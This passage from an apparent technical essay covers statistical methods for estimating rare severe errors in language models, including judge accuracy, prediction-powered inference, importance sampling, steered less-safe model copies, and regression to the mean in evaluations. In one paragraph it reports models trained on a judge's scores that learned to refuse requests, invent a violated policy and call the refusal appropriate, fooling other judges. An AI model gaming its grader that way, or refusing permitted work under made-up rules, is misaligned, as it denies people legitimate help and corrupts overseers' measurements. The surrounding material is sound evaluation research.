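Several studies have found judges whose accuracy depends on what they grade. Human raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, mostly produced by attacks on a model's safeguards, and rated only about 22% as harmful. In a sample balanced so that guessing would be right half the time, another judge was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% on another model's. In one comparison, the attack that ranked most successful by the judge's count ranked least successful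 after a correction for false flags.

Crayton's own case study compared prompts instead of models. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and some prompts pressured them to give a confident answer. The automatic scorer had an F1 score of 0.916 (a common summary of accuracy, where 1 is perfect), but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between prompts. Chance may explain part of that range, since each prompt had only 48 graded responses. A check on 300 matched cases gave firmer evidence. One kind of pressure raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points when the scorer graded the responses, but by 2.3 points when a separate language model graded them, and that smaller rise could have been zero.

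Applying the same correction to two models' scores can make the measured difference between them less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge scored it 12.7 points lower. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, put it 33 points lower, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is small for a poor judge, so it magnifies the error caused by any difference in how accurately the judge grades the two models. When the judge's accuracy was estimated separately for each model, the interval included zero but ran from −64 to +53 points.

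Training against a judge is especially likely to cause such differences, because it rewards any output the judge rates well, including outputs that exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on scores from various judges and then graded the results with a stronger judge. When the training judge did not reason before scoring, its scores kept rising while the stronger judge's scores began to fall. A developer who measured progress with the training judge would have reported steady improvement.

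*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) separates this effect from the judge's ordinary mistakes by measuring how far judge errors rise above their level at the start of training. A developer can do the same by comparing the judge's grades with human grades on both the old and the new model. This is worthwhile even if the judge wasn't used in training, because newer models give judges different kinds of answers from those they learned to grade, as *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) points out.

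### What checks on the judge cost

Having people confirm every flag takes little work relative to its value. In the third row of the table, they would read the 212 flagged conversations out of 20,000. The graders should see both models' outputs in mixed order, without the model's name or the judge's verdict, so that their expectations do not favor the new model. This adds almost no work, although a grader may still recognize a model by its style.

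Blind human grades can also show whether a judge exaggerates an improvement. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of four model judges preferred the trained model's answer to the original's in 63.3% of comparisons, while a majority of human raters did so in 50.7%. Both groups favored the trained model, but the humans declared more ties. The human raters were not experts, and the sample was small.

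Overall agreement with humans is weaker evidence. For *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated 150 responses without knowing the model, the stage of training or the judge's score. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.786 against 0.807, where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper concludes that the judge can track relative changes but not absolute levels. However, a single agreement figure for responses from 11 models doesn't show that the judge is equally accurate on each model, which a comparison between them requires.

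Finding missed errors takes much more grading. People can estimate how many severe errors the judge missed by grading a random sample of the outputs it passed. In the plain case, the judge passes about 9,900 of the old model's conversations. If people grade 1,000 of these and find no severe errors, the rest could still contain nearly 30, three times as many as the judge caught. To show with 95% confidence that the judge missed no more errors than it caught, they would have to grade around 3,000 and find none. In the third row of the table, where the judge misses seven of the new model's ten errors, a sample of 1,000 would include none of the seven almost half the time.

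Testing the judge on known severe errors takes less work. Suppose people collect 50 such errors from each model without using the judge, and the judge catches 45 of the old model's but only 15 of the new model's. Those 100 cases are enough to show clearly that the judge is less sensitive to the new model's errors. But errors that people can find easily, for example by using difficult prompts, may be easier or harder for the judge to catch than errors in ordinary use.

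A second judge that played no part in training costs little and can expose tricks that work only on the first, but judges share weaknesses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that several judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and that averaging their scores did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues found that models trained on a reasoning judge's scores learned to refuse a request, invent a policy that the request violated and then declare the refusal appropriate. This fooled the stronger judge whose verdicts and reasoning were used to train the reasoning judge, and it also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. A drop in severe errors is suspect if it appears in only one judge's scores, but agreement between two judges does not replace human grading.

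### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a large number of judge verdicts with a small random sample that people have also graded. Scoring each verdict as 1 for a severe error and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

p = f − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict),

where the average is over the human-graded sample. The subtraction removes the judge's net error, so the estimate is correct on average however poor the judge is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples it has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

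When errors are rare, prediction-powered inference (PPI) can give a less precise estimate than the human grades alone. Suppose the true error rate is 0.1% and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, the PPI estimate then has about ten times the variance of an estimate from the human grades alone, even with unlimited judge verdicts. This is because a thousand human-graded outputs contain about one severe error but ten false flags from the judge, and random variation in the number of false flags adds to the variance of the estimate.

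A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

p = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the human-graded set).

The analyst chooses λ to make the variance as small as possible. With a useless judge λ is zero, and only the human grades count. In the same example, the best λ is about 0.08, and the savings depend heavily on specificity:

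| Judge's specificity | Human grades needed, compared with no judge |
|---|---|
| 99% | 93% |
| 99.9% | 57% |
| 99.99% | 19% |

PPI++ therefore saves a lot of human work only when false flags are rarer than severe errors, or only slightly more common. Comparing two models also requires a human-graded sample from each. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma 3 as more accurate, but it estimated the gap at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value.

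The two methods also need different calibration data. A random sample of 1,000 outputs contains only about one severe error, so a developer may want to add known severe errors to it. Lee and colleagues show that this biases PPI, which assumes that errors are as common in the human-graded sample as in the test. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the human-graded sample and the test.

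*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) improves on these methods by restricting the judge's error rates to a range that the human grades make plausible. This lowered the mean squared error of the estimates by up to about 9%, or about 30% when combined with grouping outputs by the judge's confidence. These gains are useful but small next to the roughly tenfold penalty for imperfect specificity in the example above.

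### When experts disagree about severity

All these methods treat the human verdict as the truth, but people disagree too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired raters' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether an output was harmful. If two people agreed at that rate on the 109 flags in the plain case, they would still disagree on five or six of them, and only nine of the 109 are real errors.

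Some disagreements between graders come from slips of attention, which additional graders can correct. Others are real differences of opinion about how bad an outcome is, which more grading doesn't settle. Suppose all the experts call 6 of the old model's outputs and 2 of the new model's severe, but they split on another 6 from the old model and 5 from the new. Leaving out the disputed outputs gives 6 against 2, a 67% reduction. Including them gives 12 against 7, a 42% reduction. A voting rule fixed in advance prevents the developer from choosing the better figure afterwards, but the experts' disagreement still limits how precisely anyone can state the reduction, and reporting both figures shows readers that limit.

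Grading mistakes affect small improvements the most. *How Many Raters Do You Need?* finds that the closer two models are in performance, the more raters it takes to compare them reliably, and that the number needed can be more than is usual in practice.

Replacing experts with models doesn't remove the disagreement. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, had seven automated safety judges grade about 563,000 outputs. The judges' agreement was 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to about 0.8 when the researchers kept only outputs that either no judge or at least five judges had flagged, but this discarded 45% of the data. Such filtering could make a new model's errors look rarer than the old model's when they are only more ambiguous, because more of them would be discarded.

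A judge may not apply the definition of severity in its instructions, even if the definition is precise. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their built-in one. Yet in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewording the grading policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the judges' usual inconsistency. Between 18% and 43% of all the flips were on cases with a clear answer. Both models being compared therefore need the same judge version and exactly the same instructions, since even a much smaller shift could exceed a true error rate of 0.1%.

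## Can rare errors be measured with fewer samples?

Most of the conversations sampled in the tests described so far contain no errors. A developer who knows which conversations are more likely to contain errors can test those more often, then adjust the estimated error rate to correct for the oversampling. Several recent methods use this idea, and some need less than a tenth as many samples as direct sampling.

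To compare two models, a method must also estimate each model's error rate precisely enough. Let r be the relative standard error of each estimate (its standard error divided by the rate). If the two estimates are independent, the logarithm of the rate ratio has a standard error of about √2 × r. For an 80% chance of confirming a true halving of the error rate, r can be at most about 17.5%. For a 70% reduction, it can be about 30%. Direct sampling reaches an r of 17.5% once it has found about 33 errors from each model.

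An error can be rare because few prompts lead to it, or because a given prompt leads to it only once in many answers. Early work on language models studied the first case. It estimated how often prompts from an artificial distribution make a model choose one particular token (a word or part of a word), according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes the more ambitious goal of estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure without finding any input that causes it. Most newer methods still need to observe failures, even if only in an altered version of the model.

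### Stratified and importance sampling

Suppose 2% of the conversations in the plain case are about drug doses, and the old model makes a severe error in 4% of these but in only 0.02% of the others. Its overall error rate is still about 0.1%, but about 80% of its severe errors come from the conversations about drug doses.

In stratified sampling, the developer tests each group separately and combines the results according to the groups' real frequencies:

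p = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are the groups' shares of real use (2% and 98%) and p₁ and p₂ are their measured error rates. The variance of this estimate is W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂, so it depends on how the developer divides the tests between the groups:

| Drug-dose tests | Other tests | Standard error | Ordinary tests for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9,800 | 0.031% | 10,300 |
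| 2,200 | 7,800 | 0.018% | 31,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.020% | 24,000 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.044% | 5,100 |

With the best division of tests between the groups, 10,000 stratified tests are as informative as about 31,000 unstratified ones, but putting too many tests into the risky group is worse than not stratifying. Even if the developer knew the error rate on drug doses exactly, the gain could not exceed a factor of about five, because a fifth of the errors occur elsewhere and are as hard to find as before.

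Importance sampling extends this to any change in how the test draws its cases. If a case x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test, the estimated error rate is

(1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a severe error and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the weight of the case. If half the tests are about drug doses, each of those has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each of the others has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. In 10,000 tests, the developer would expect about 200 errors on drug doses and one elsewhere, which gives (200 × 0.04 + 1 × 1.96)/10,000, or 0.1%.

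The single error outside drug doses counts as much as 49 errors on drug doses. The estimate would have been 0.08% without it and 0.12% with a second such error. The 201 errors therefore give only as much precision as about 24 equally weighted errors, by the same effective-error calculation used for clustered results.

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if every kind of error that can occur in real use can also occur in the test. If the developer tested only conversations about drug doses, the estimate would be close to 0.08% with a very small standard error, and nothing in the data would show that a fifth of the errors were missing. The usual safeguard is defensive sampling, which draws a fixed share of the tests from the real distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. But 10,000 tests would then include only 1,000 ordinary conversations, and a kind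 of error that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in them.

### Learning where errors concentrate

In the drug-dose example, the developer already knew where the errors were. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use a method that locates errors during the test. They studied wrong answers to school mathematics problems, not severe errors. Each of their nine templates had slots for names and numbers and produced about 100,000 versions of a problem. They tested three fairly small models and took the majority vote of several attempts as each model's answer.

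The errors were highly concentrated on particular input values. On one template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct made 86% of its errors when the number of cups of water was 1, apparently because it began converting cups to teaspoons when the problem gave only a ratio. On another, gpt-oss-20b made 82% of its errors when a fraction was 2/7. On a third, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 81% of its errors when an area was 35, and it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

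Kim and colleagues find such values with the cross-entropy method, an older technique for rare events:

1. Give every value in each slot the same probability and draw a batch of problems.
2. Keep the problems that the model got wrong, and weight each by its real probability divided by its current probability.
3. For each slot, calculate each value's weighted share of the errors, and move the value's probability a tenth of the way toward that share.
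4. Draw a new batch and repeat, for ten rounds in all.
5. Mix in some ordinary sampling and calculate the weighted error rate.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the method cut the number of problems needed for an equally narrow confidence interval by a factor of 156 compared with ordinary sampling. The factor was typically between 1 (no reduction) and 10. It also depended on voting across several attempts at each problem, which removes random mistakes and leaves systematic ones. For the same model and template, the factor was about 1 with four attempts per problem, about 3 with eight and 156 with sixteen. The reduction would probably be smaller for a chatbot that gives each user a single answer.

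A developer's intervals may also be less reliable than the ones behind these gains. Kim and colleagues report only settings in which the 99% interval contained the true rate in 98% to 100% of repeated trials. They could check this because they had already collected many answers to every problem, which let them calculate the true rate by resampling those answers a billion times. A developer testing a new model would not know the true rate and so could not make the same check.

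The method is precise enough to compare models. Its relative standard errors were mostly between 0.2% and 5%, well below the 17.5% needed to detect a halving of the error rate. On one template, with each answer chosen by a vote among sixteen attempts, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math on 0.0614%. However, those figures came from evaluations of a million problems, and direct sampling could have distinguished the two models with about 53,000 problems each. The method is more useful when errors are rarer or differences between models are smaller.

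The method doesn't need access to the inside of the model, but it does need inputs with known probabilities and a reliable way to grade the answers. Mathematics templates provide both. Real conversations have no template slots, so a developer would have to describe them by features such as topic, length and language, and know how common each combination is. The method can also miss some kinds of error. If the first batches contain only one kind, later batches concentrate on it, and only the part of the sample drawn from the ordinary distribution is likely to find the others.

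### Sampling from a less safe copy of the model

To measure how often a fixed prompt produces a rare harmful answer, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, change the model that writes the answers, since choosing different prompts doesn't help. They first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five open-weight models. With one answer per request at temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. In 10,000 random samples per request, Llama did so at least once for 74% of the requests and Qwen for 64%.

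To estimate the probability of a rare harmful answer with fewer samples, one method builds a less safe copy of the model by activation steering. It takes the difference between the model's average internal activations on harmful and on harmless examples, and adds a multiple of that difference to the activations while the copy writes. Each harmful answer from the copy then gets a weight equal to the original model's probability of writing that exact answer, divided by the copy's.

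If the copy is too different from the original, a few answers get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the original model's token probabilities into the copy's, which also ensures that the copy can produce anything the original can. They may also use the copy for only the first part of an answer and the original for the rest. They choose how strongly to steer the copy, how much to blend and where to switch models with the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the requests.

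With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling across their experiments, including those on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts. But 10,000 direct samples give an imprecise benchmark when one answer in 10,000 is harmful, because they contain only one harmful answer on average and the estimate's relative standard error is about 100%. The researchers also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, so the smallest estimates remain unchecked.

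The estimates for individual prompts were also sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, but one rewording raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. A developer therefore can't infer much about the rate across users from a precise estimate for one wording. To compare two models, a developer has to average over many wordings, and a few of them may account for most of the average.

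The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. It also assumes that steering produces more of the same kinds of harmful answer that the original model would give. Blending makes every answer possible in theory, but if steering promotes one kind of harm, a sample of 1,000 may contain no examples of another.

### Extrapolating from a version that fails more often

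A developer who has fine-tuned a model to remove an error already has a less safe version, the model before fine-tuning. Reichherzer and colleagues' method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), uses the difference between the two versions. In their main example, described earlier, direct sampling took a few hundred thousand rollouts to show that fine-tuning had made Qwen3-8B less likely to compare secret tokens insecurely. The model completes a Python function and fails if it compares the tokens with `==` instead of the secure `hmac.compare_digest`.

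#### Amplify

Call the original model M and the fine-tuned one N. After any partial answer h, each model gives a probability to every possible next token u. The difference between them is

d(u|h) = log p_M(u|h) − log p_N(u|h).

ALE uses this difference to define a range of artificial models:

log p_α(u|h) = log p_M(u|h) + α d(u|h) − log Z_α(h),

where Z_α(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the original. Positive values go further in the same direction, reversing the effect of fine-tuning and then exaggerating the reversal, until the failure becomes common.

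An earlier method, logit-path extrapolation, measures the failure rate at several values of α where failures are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line back to the model of interest. In the token example, four measurements with 4,096 rollouts in total gave estimates within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts for both models, with 87 times fewer rollouts. Reichherzer and colleagues say that part of this success was luck, since nothing guarantees that the trend stays linear.

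#### Locate

ALE needs only one measurement, so it has to choose α carefully. If α is too low there are few failures to learn from, and if it is too high the failure rate approaches 100% and the line bends. To choose without grading any answers, ALE measures D(α), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the artificial model's answers and the original's, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the only change were in how often failures occur, the divergence would be

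D(α) ≈ P ln(P/q) + (1 − P) ln[(1 − P)/(1 − q)],

where P is the failure rate at α and q is the original model's failure rate. As P approaches 1, D levels off at −ln q. ALE estimates that plateau, D_max, uses e^(−D_max) in place of q, and solves the equation for P at each value of α. The result is too crude to serve as an estimate of the failure rate, because the content of the answers changes too, but it shows where the logarithm of the rate rises steadily. ALE measures at the upper end of that stretch, which was α = 4.5 in the token example.

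#### Estimate

At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 rollouts failed, or 12.1%. To extend the line, ALE also needs its slope, which it gets from the failures themselves. For each failing answer y, it calculates a score that measures how quickly the answer becomes more likely as α rises:

G(y) = Σ_t [d(y_t|h_t) − average of d(u|h_t) over possible next tokens u].

The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm equals the average score among failures. With P* as the measured rate, α* as the chosen α and s as the average score, the estimate at any other setting β is

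P(β) = P* × exp[(β − α*) s].

Setting β to 0 gives the original model's failure rate, and setting it to −1 gives the fine-tuned model's. As a check, ALE also calculates an importance-sampling estimate from the same rollouts, weighting each failure by p_β(y)/p_α*(y).

Suppose the slope in the token example were 1.5. The estimated rate would be 0.121 × e^(−6.75), or 1.4 in 10,000, for the original model and 0.121 × e^(−8.25), or 0.3 in 10,000, for the fine-tuned model. The ratio of the fine-tuned model's rate to the original's is e^(−s), where s is the slope, because the measured rate cancels out. If the slope were 0.1 too low, the two rates would be 57% and 73% too high, but their ratio would be only 11% too high.

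This makes the ratio less sensitive to chance than either rate, but the comparison then rests entirely on a slope measured far from both models. ALE also gives no extrapolated estimate when the slope is zero or negative, so the fine-tuned model appears safer whenever there is such an estimate. The extrapolation alone therefore can't test whether fine-tuning helped. The importance-sampling estimate or direct counts could reveal an increase in the error rate.

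#### How accurate the estimates are

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 model-task pairs, with failure rates down to a few in 100,000. The extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 cases, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. In a comparison that used short expressions and equal numbers of graded rollouts, a line through four measurements had a typical error of a factor of 2.1.

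For five pairs of versions that write whole functions, the paper gives both direct counts and estimates for each version. By direct count, the failure rate fell by 92% to 99%, and ALE's rate ratios differ from the counted ones by factors of 1.1 to 3.8. Such errors matter little when the failure rate has fallen by 99%. But if the true reduction were 30%, an error of a factor of 1.5 could make it look like a halving or a slight increase.

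The functions also show how amplification can miss a kind of failure. For one fine-tuned model, the amplified model's failures included none of the failing programs found by direct sampling. The importance-sampling estimate was about 77 times too low, and its 95% interval was far below the true rate. The extrapolated estimate was only 31% too high. For another model, where amplification reproduced 12% of the failures, the extrapolated estimate was eight times too low. A developer can detect this problem only by counting failures directly, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

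In a further experiment, raising α by three steps made one importance-sampling estimate 283 times too low, because the larger shift left out one answer that had supplied 99% of the estimate. High values of α also cause problems for extrapolation. On one task, the amplified model failed in 698 of 1,024 rollouts, and extrapolation would have overestimated the two models' rates by factors of 11 and 71. ALE gives no estimate when more than half the rollouts fail, but Reichherzer and colleagues added that rule after they had the direct counts for this task.

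ALE needs the full next-token probabilities of both models, and both must split text into tokens the same way. It suits a developer's comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning, but not a comparison of products from different companies. The evidence so far covers only versions of Qwen3-8B, short pieces of code and fixed prompts.

### Splitting promising partial answers

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and controls which of its unfinished answers continue. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physical simulation. The program starts many answers to one prompt, pauses them after a few tokens and sorts them into groups. It then copies answers in groups with few members and drops some from groups with many, adjusting their weights so that each group's total stays the same. It repeats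 this until the answers are finished, then adds up the weights of the errors.

Suppose 100 partial answers start with a weight of 0.01 each, and at the first pause 98 look harmless and 2 look threatening. The program continues 50 answers from each group. Each harmless one now has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each threatening one 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If 5 of the threatening answers end in a severe error and none of the others do, the estimated error rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

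The estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups, but poor groups make it imprecise. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model, with a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 answers. Grouping unfinished stories by how toxic they were so far did worse than direct sampling, perhaps because the first few words are a poor guide to how toxic a story will become. Grouping first by the model's internal activations and later by toxicity did better, and the best version was as precise as direct sampling with about twice as many samples.

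That gain is too small to compare two models at such a low rate. The best version's estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000, close to the true rate, but their standard deviation was 2.0 in 100,000 with 14,336 samples per run. Detecting a halving from this rate would take about 3.8 million direct samples per model, or about 1.8 million with a twofold gain.

Results on larger models were mixed. For harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the method came closer to the true rates than Angell and colleagues' method did with the same number of samples. But in two of the three categories shown, where the rates were between 2% and 4%, the spread between runs was no smaller than direct sampling would have given. In the category with the lowest rate, 0.25%, the spread was less than half what direct sampling would have given, although this is based on only five runs.

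The weighted ensemble does have an advantage when the definition of an error changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the answers, so more of them counted as errors. With the lowest threshold, the steering method's estimate was 58% off because that method had been targeted at the original, narrower definition. The weighted ensemble's estimates were off by 1% to 14%. A developer who later changes the severity threshold could therefore reuse the answers, as long as the program kept them all with their weights.

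Splitting requires control over the model while it is writing, and the best groups also require access to its internal activations. Because every token comes from the original model, splitting can in principle produce any error the model can make. In practice, the program can drop an answer that looks harmless until its last sentence, and copying doesn't help find errors that show no early signs.

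*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to prompts. The paper's program, RareTrap, turns random numbers into short strings of tokens and sends them to a model. It keeps the prompts that produce the worst behavior, makes small changes to them, and accepts a change only if the behavior stays at least as bad as the current threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. If 10% of prompts pass each of three successive thresholds and 20% of the last group reach the target, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

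RareTrap needs only the model's answers, and Eshra and colleagues used it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 queries. Estimates from so few queries must be rough. With 100 prompts per stage in the example, the relative standard error would be about 56% even if the prompts were independent, which they aren't because many are variations of one another. The method also needs behavior that varies by degree, such as the excessive length and repetition that Eshra and colleagues measured. Deleting a database doesn't meet this requirement, because an agent either does it or doesn't.

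The larger problem for a claim about real use is that real users don't write prompts like these. Eshra and colleagues say their rates do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment. They see the artificial prompts as a common standard for comparing models, but a model could do better on them and worse on real conversations.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A developer may also want to know whether any prompt among the next 100,000 will reliably cause a failure, after testing only 1,000. Jones and colleagues approach this by estimating, for each test prompt, the probability that an answer shows the behavior. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases. They convert each probability p to a score

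ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and use a result from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums and minimums. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts with a score above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, when ψ is high. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is therefore

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to a larger n and convert the result back to a probability.

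For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1%. At these thresholds, −ln p is 9.2 and 6.9, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts lowers −ln p by a quarter. If that pattern continues, −ln p falls to 5.2 at 10,000 prompts and 3.9 at 100,000, which gives a forecast failure probability of about 2% for the worst of 100,000 prompts.

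Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with making dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using Claude models available at the time. Their forecasts of the worst result among 90,000 prompts, based on only 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Most of these tests used the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment with sampled answers also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

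Forecasts this rough are useful for deciding whether a failure is likely to appear after release, but not for showing that it has become half as common. In a related experiment from the same paper, Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to choose which of two models would write the more effective attack prompts for a given budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true probabilities differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

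The method also gives no estimate of its uncertainty, and it fits a line to only ten prompts. It assumes that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The forecast will be wrong if users find a new way to provoke an error, or if the ten worst prompts all cause one kind of failure while a rarer kind grows faster with scale, and this won't be visible in the test data.

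Estimating each prompt's failure probability can take a lot of computation, but the methods can be combined to reduce it. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates in place of the probability of a specific target sentence. From 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a prompt whose failure probability exceeded various thresholds. Both groups came from the same set of rewordings, so this did not test the predictions on new kinds of request.

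### Using these methods to compare two models

Comparing two models adds another risk. If the developer uses the old model's errors to choose where to test the new one, the new model may look safer because its errors are somewhere else. Suppose 99% of the tests are about drug doses, where the old model made most of its errors. The new model makes no errors there, but its overall rate is still 0.1% because it makes more errors than the old model elsewhere. Only 100 of the 10,000 tests cover other conversations, so there is a 90% chance that the tests find no errors and the new model's estimated rate is zero.

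If half the tests were on drug doses, the developer would expect to see about five of the new model's errors. That is enough to show that the model still makes them, but fewer than the ten that ordinary sampling would find. The developer would do better to learn where errors occur for each model separately, or from both models' errors together, and to reserve a substantial part of the test for ordinary conversations.

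Importance sampling makes the judge's mistakes easier to correct, but it doesn't correct them itself. If half the tests were about drug doses, the earlier judge, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would flag about 279 of the old model's conversations. About 181 of those flags would be real errors, compared with 9 of 109 under ordinary sampling. The weighted rate would still be inflated to 1.09%, as before, but people checking the flags would learn far more from each one, especially if they started with those outside drug doses, which have 49 times the weight of those within.

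A claim that covers severe errors of every kind still requires ordinary sampling. In the plain case, the new model's rate was 0.03%. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 20,000 ordinary conversations free of any kind of error it hadn't thought of to show with 95% confidence that such errors add no more than half that rate. That is nearly as many as the 21,000 per model needed to confirm the 70% reduction by direct sampling. Large savings in sample size are therefore possible mainly for claims about a specific kind of error, such as plain comparisons of secret tokens.

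## How can an evaluation show a reduction that did not happen?

A developer can collect plenty of errors, grade them all correctly and still report a reduction that did not occur. This happens when earlier results influence which cases, model or test the developer uses for the final comparison. Standard significance tests assume there was no such influence, so a low p-value does not rule it out.

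### Tests built from the old model's errors

Suppose an old model fails on each of 1,000 prompts 10% of the time. The developer runs each prompt once, keeps the 100 or so that failed, and uses them to test the new model. If the new model is identical to the old one, it fails on about 10 of them. The old model failed on all 100, so failures seem to have dropped by 90%. But the old model failed on those prompts by chance, and they are no more likely to cause a failure than the other 900.

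Regression to the mean can make an evaluation show a reduction that did not happen. Cases picked for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one when measured again. A well-meaning developer can make this mistake, for example, by collecting the prompts behind reported incidents and checking how many the new model still gets wrong.

If a model is retested only on the prompts it failed, it can seem to improve even though it hasn't changed, because some of the failures were due to chance. The false reduction is smaller if some prompts are more likely to cause errors than others. When errors are rare, the share of failed prompts that fail again is roughly ρ, the correlation between rollouts of the same prompt, so the error rate seems to fall by about 1 − ρ. That is a false reduction of about 90% if ρ is 0.1, and 26% if ρ is 0.74, the median that Zhou and colleagues found on programming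 problems.

Which prompts count as "known failures" also depends on how thoroughly the developer tested. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 safety prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. About 7.5% of its answers were unsafe, whether they sampled 5 or 150 answers per prompt. But 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe answer with 5 samples each, and 1,554 did with 150. The same model's average failure rate on those prompts was therefore about 55% for the first set and 28% for the second. With another model, 8 of the 84 prompts that failed in the shorter run produced no unsafe answer in 150 further attempts.

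Grading mistakes also regress to the mean. In the earlier example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flagged 109 of the old model's 10,000 conversations, and only 9 of these contained a severe error. Suppose the developer reruns those 109 prompts on the same model, and all 9 real errors recur. The judge would flag about 8 of them again. If its false flags are random, it would also flag about one of the other 100 prompts, so the total would fall from 109 to about 9.

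Evaluators can correct this by running the old model again on the chosen prompts and ignoring the run used to choose them. In the first example, both models then fail on about 10 of the 100 prompts, and the false reduction disappears. If the new model really failed half as often, the result would be about 10 failures against 5, instead of 100 against 5, a 95% reduction. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) applies the same principle to coding agents by using past runs to choose test cases and scoring only later runs.

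A fresh baseline still doesn't make the chosen prompts a fair sample. As with importance sampling guided by the old model's errors, the new model can look safer only because its own errors occur on other prompts, and repeating the test doesn't fix this. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found this kind of bias after filtering four language datasets to make them hard for a particular model. Models fine-tuned from the same base model did much worse on the filtered sets, and the ranking of 18 models changed.

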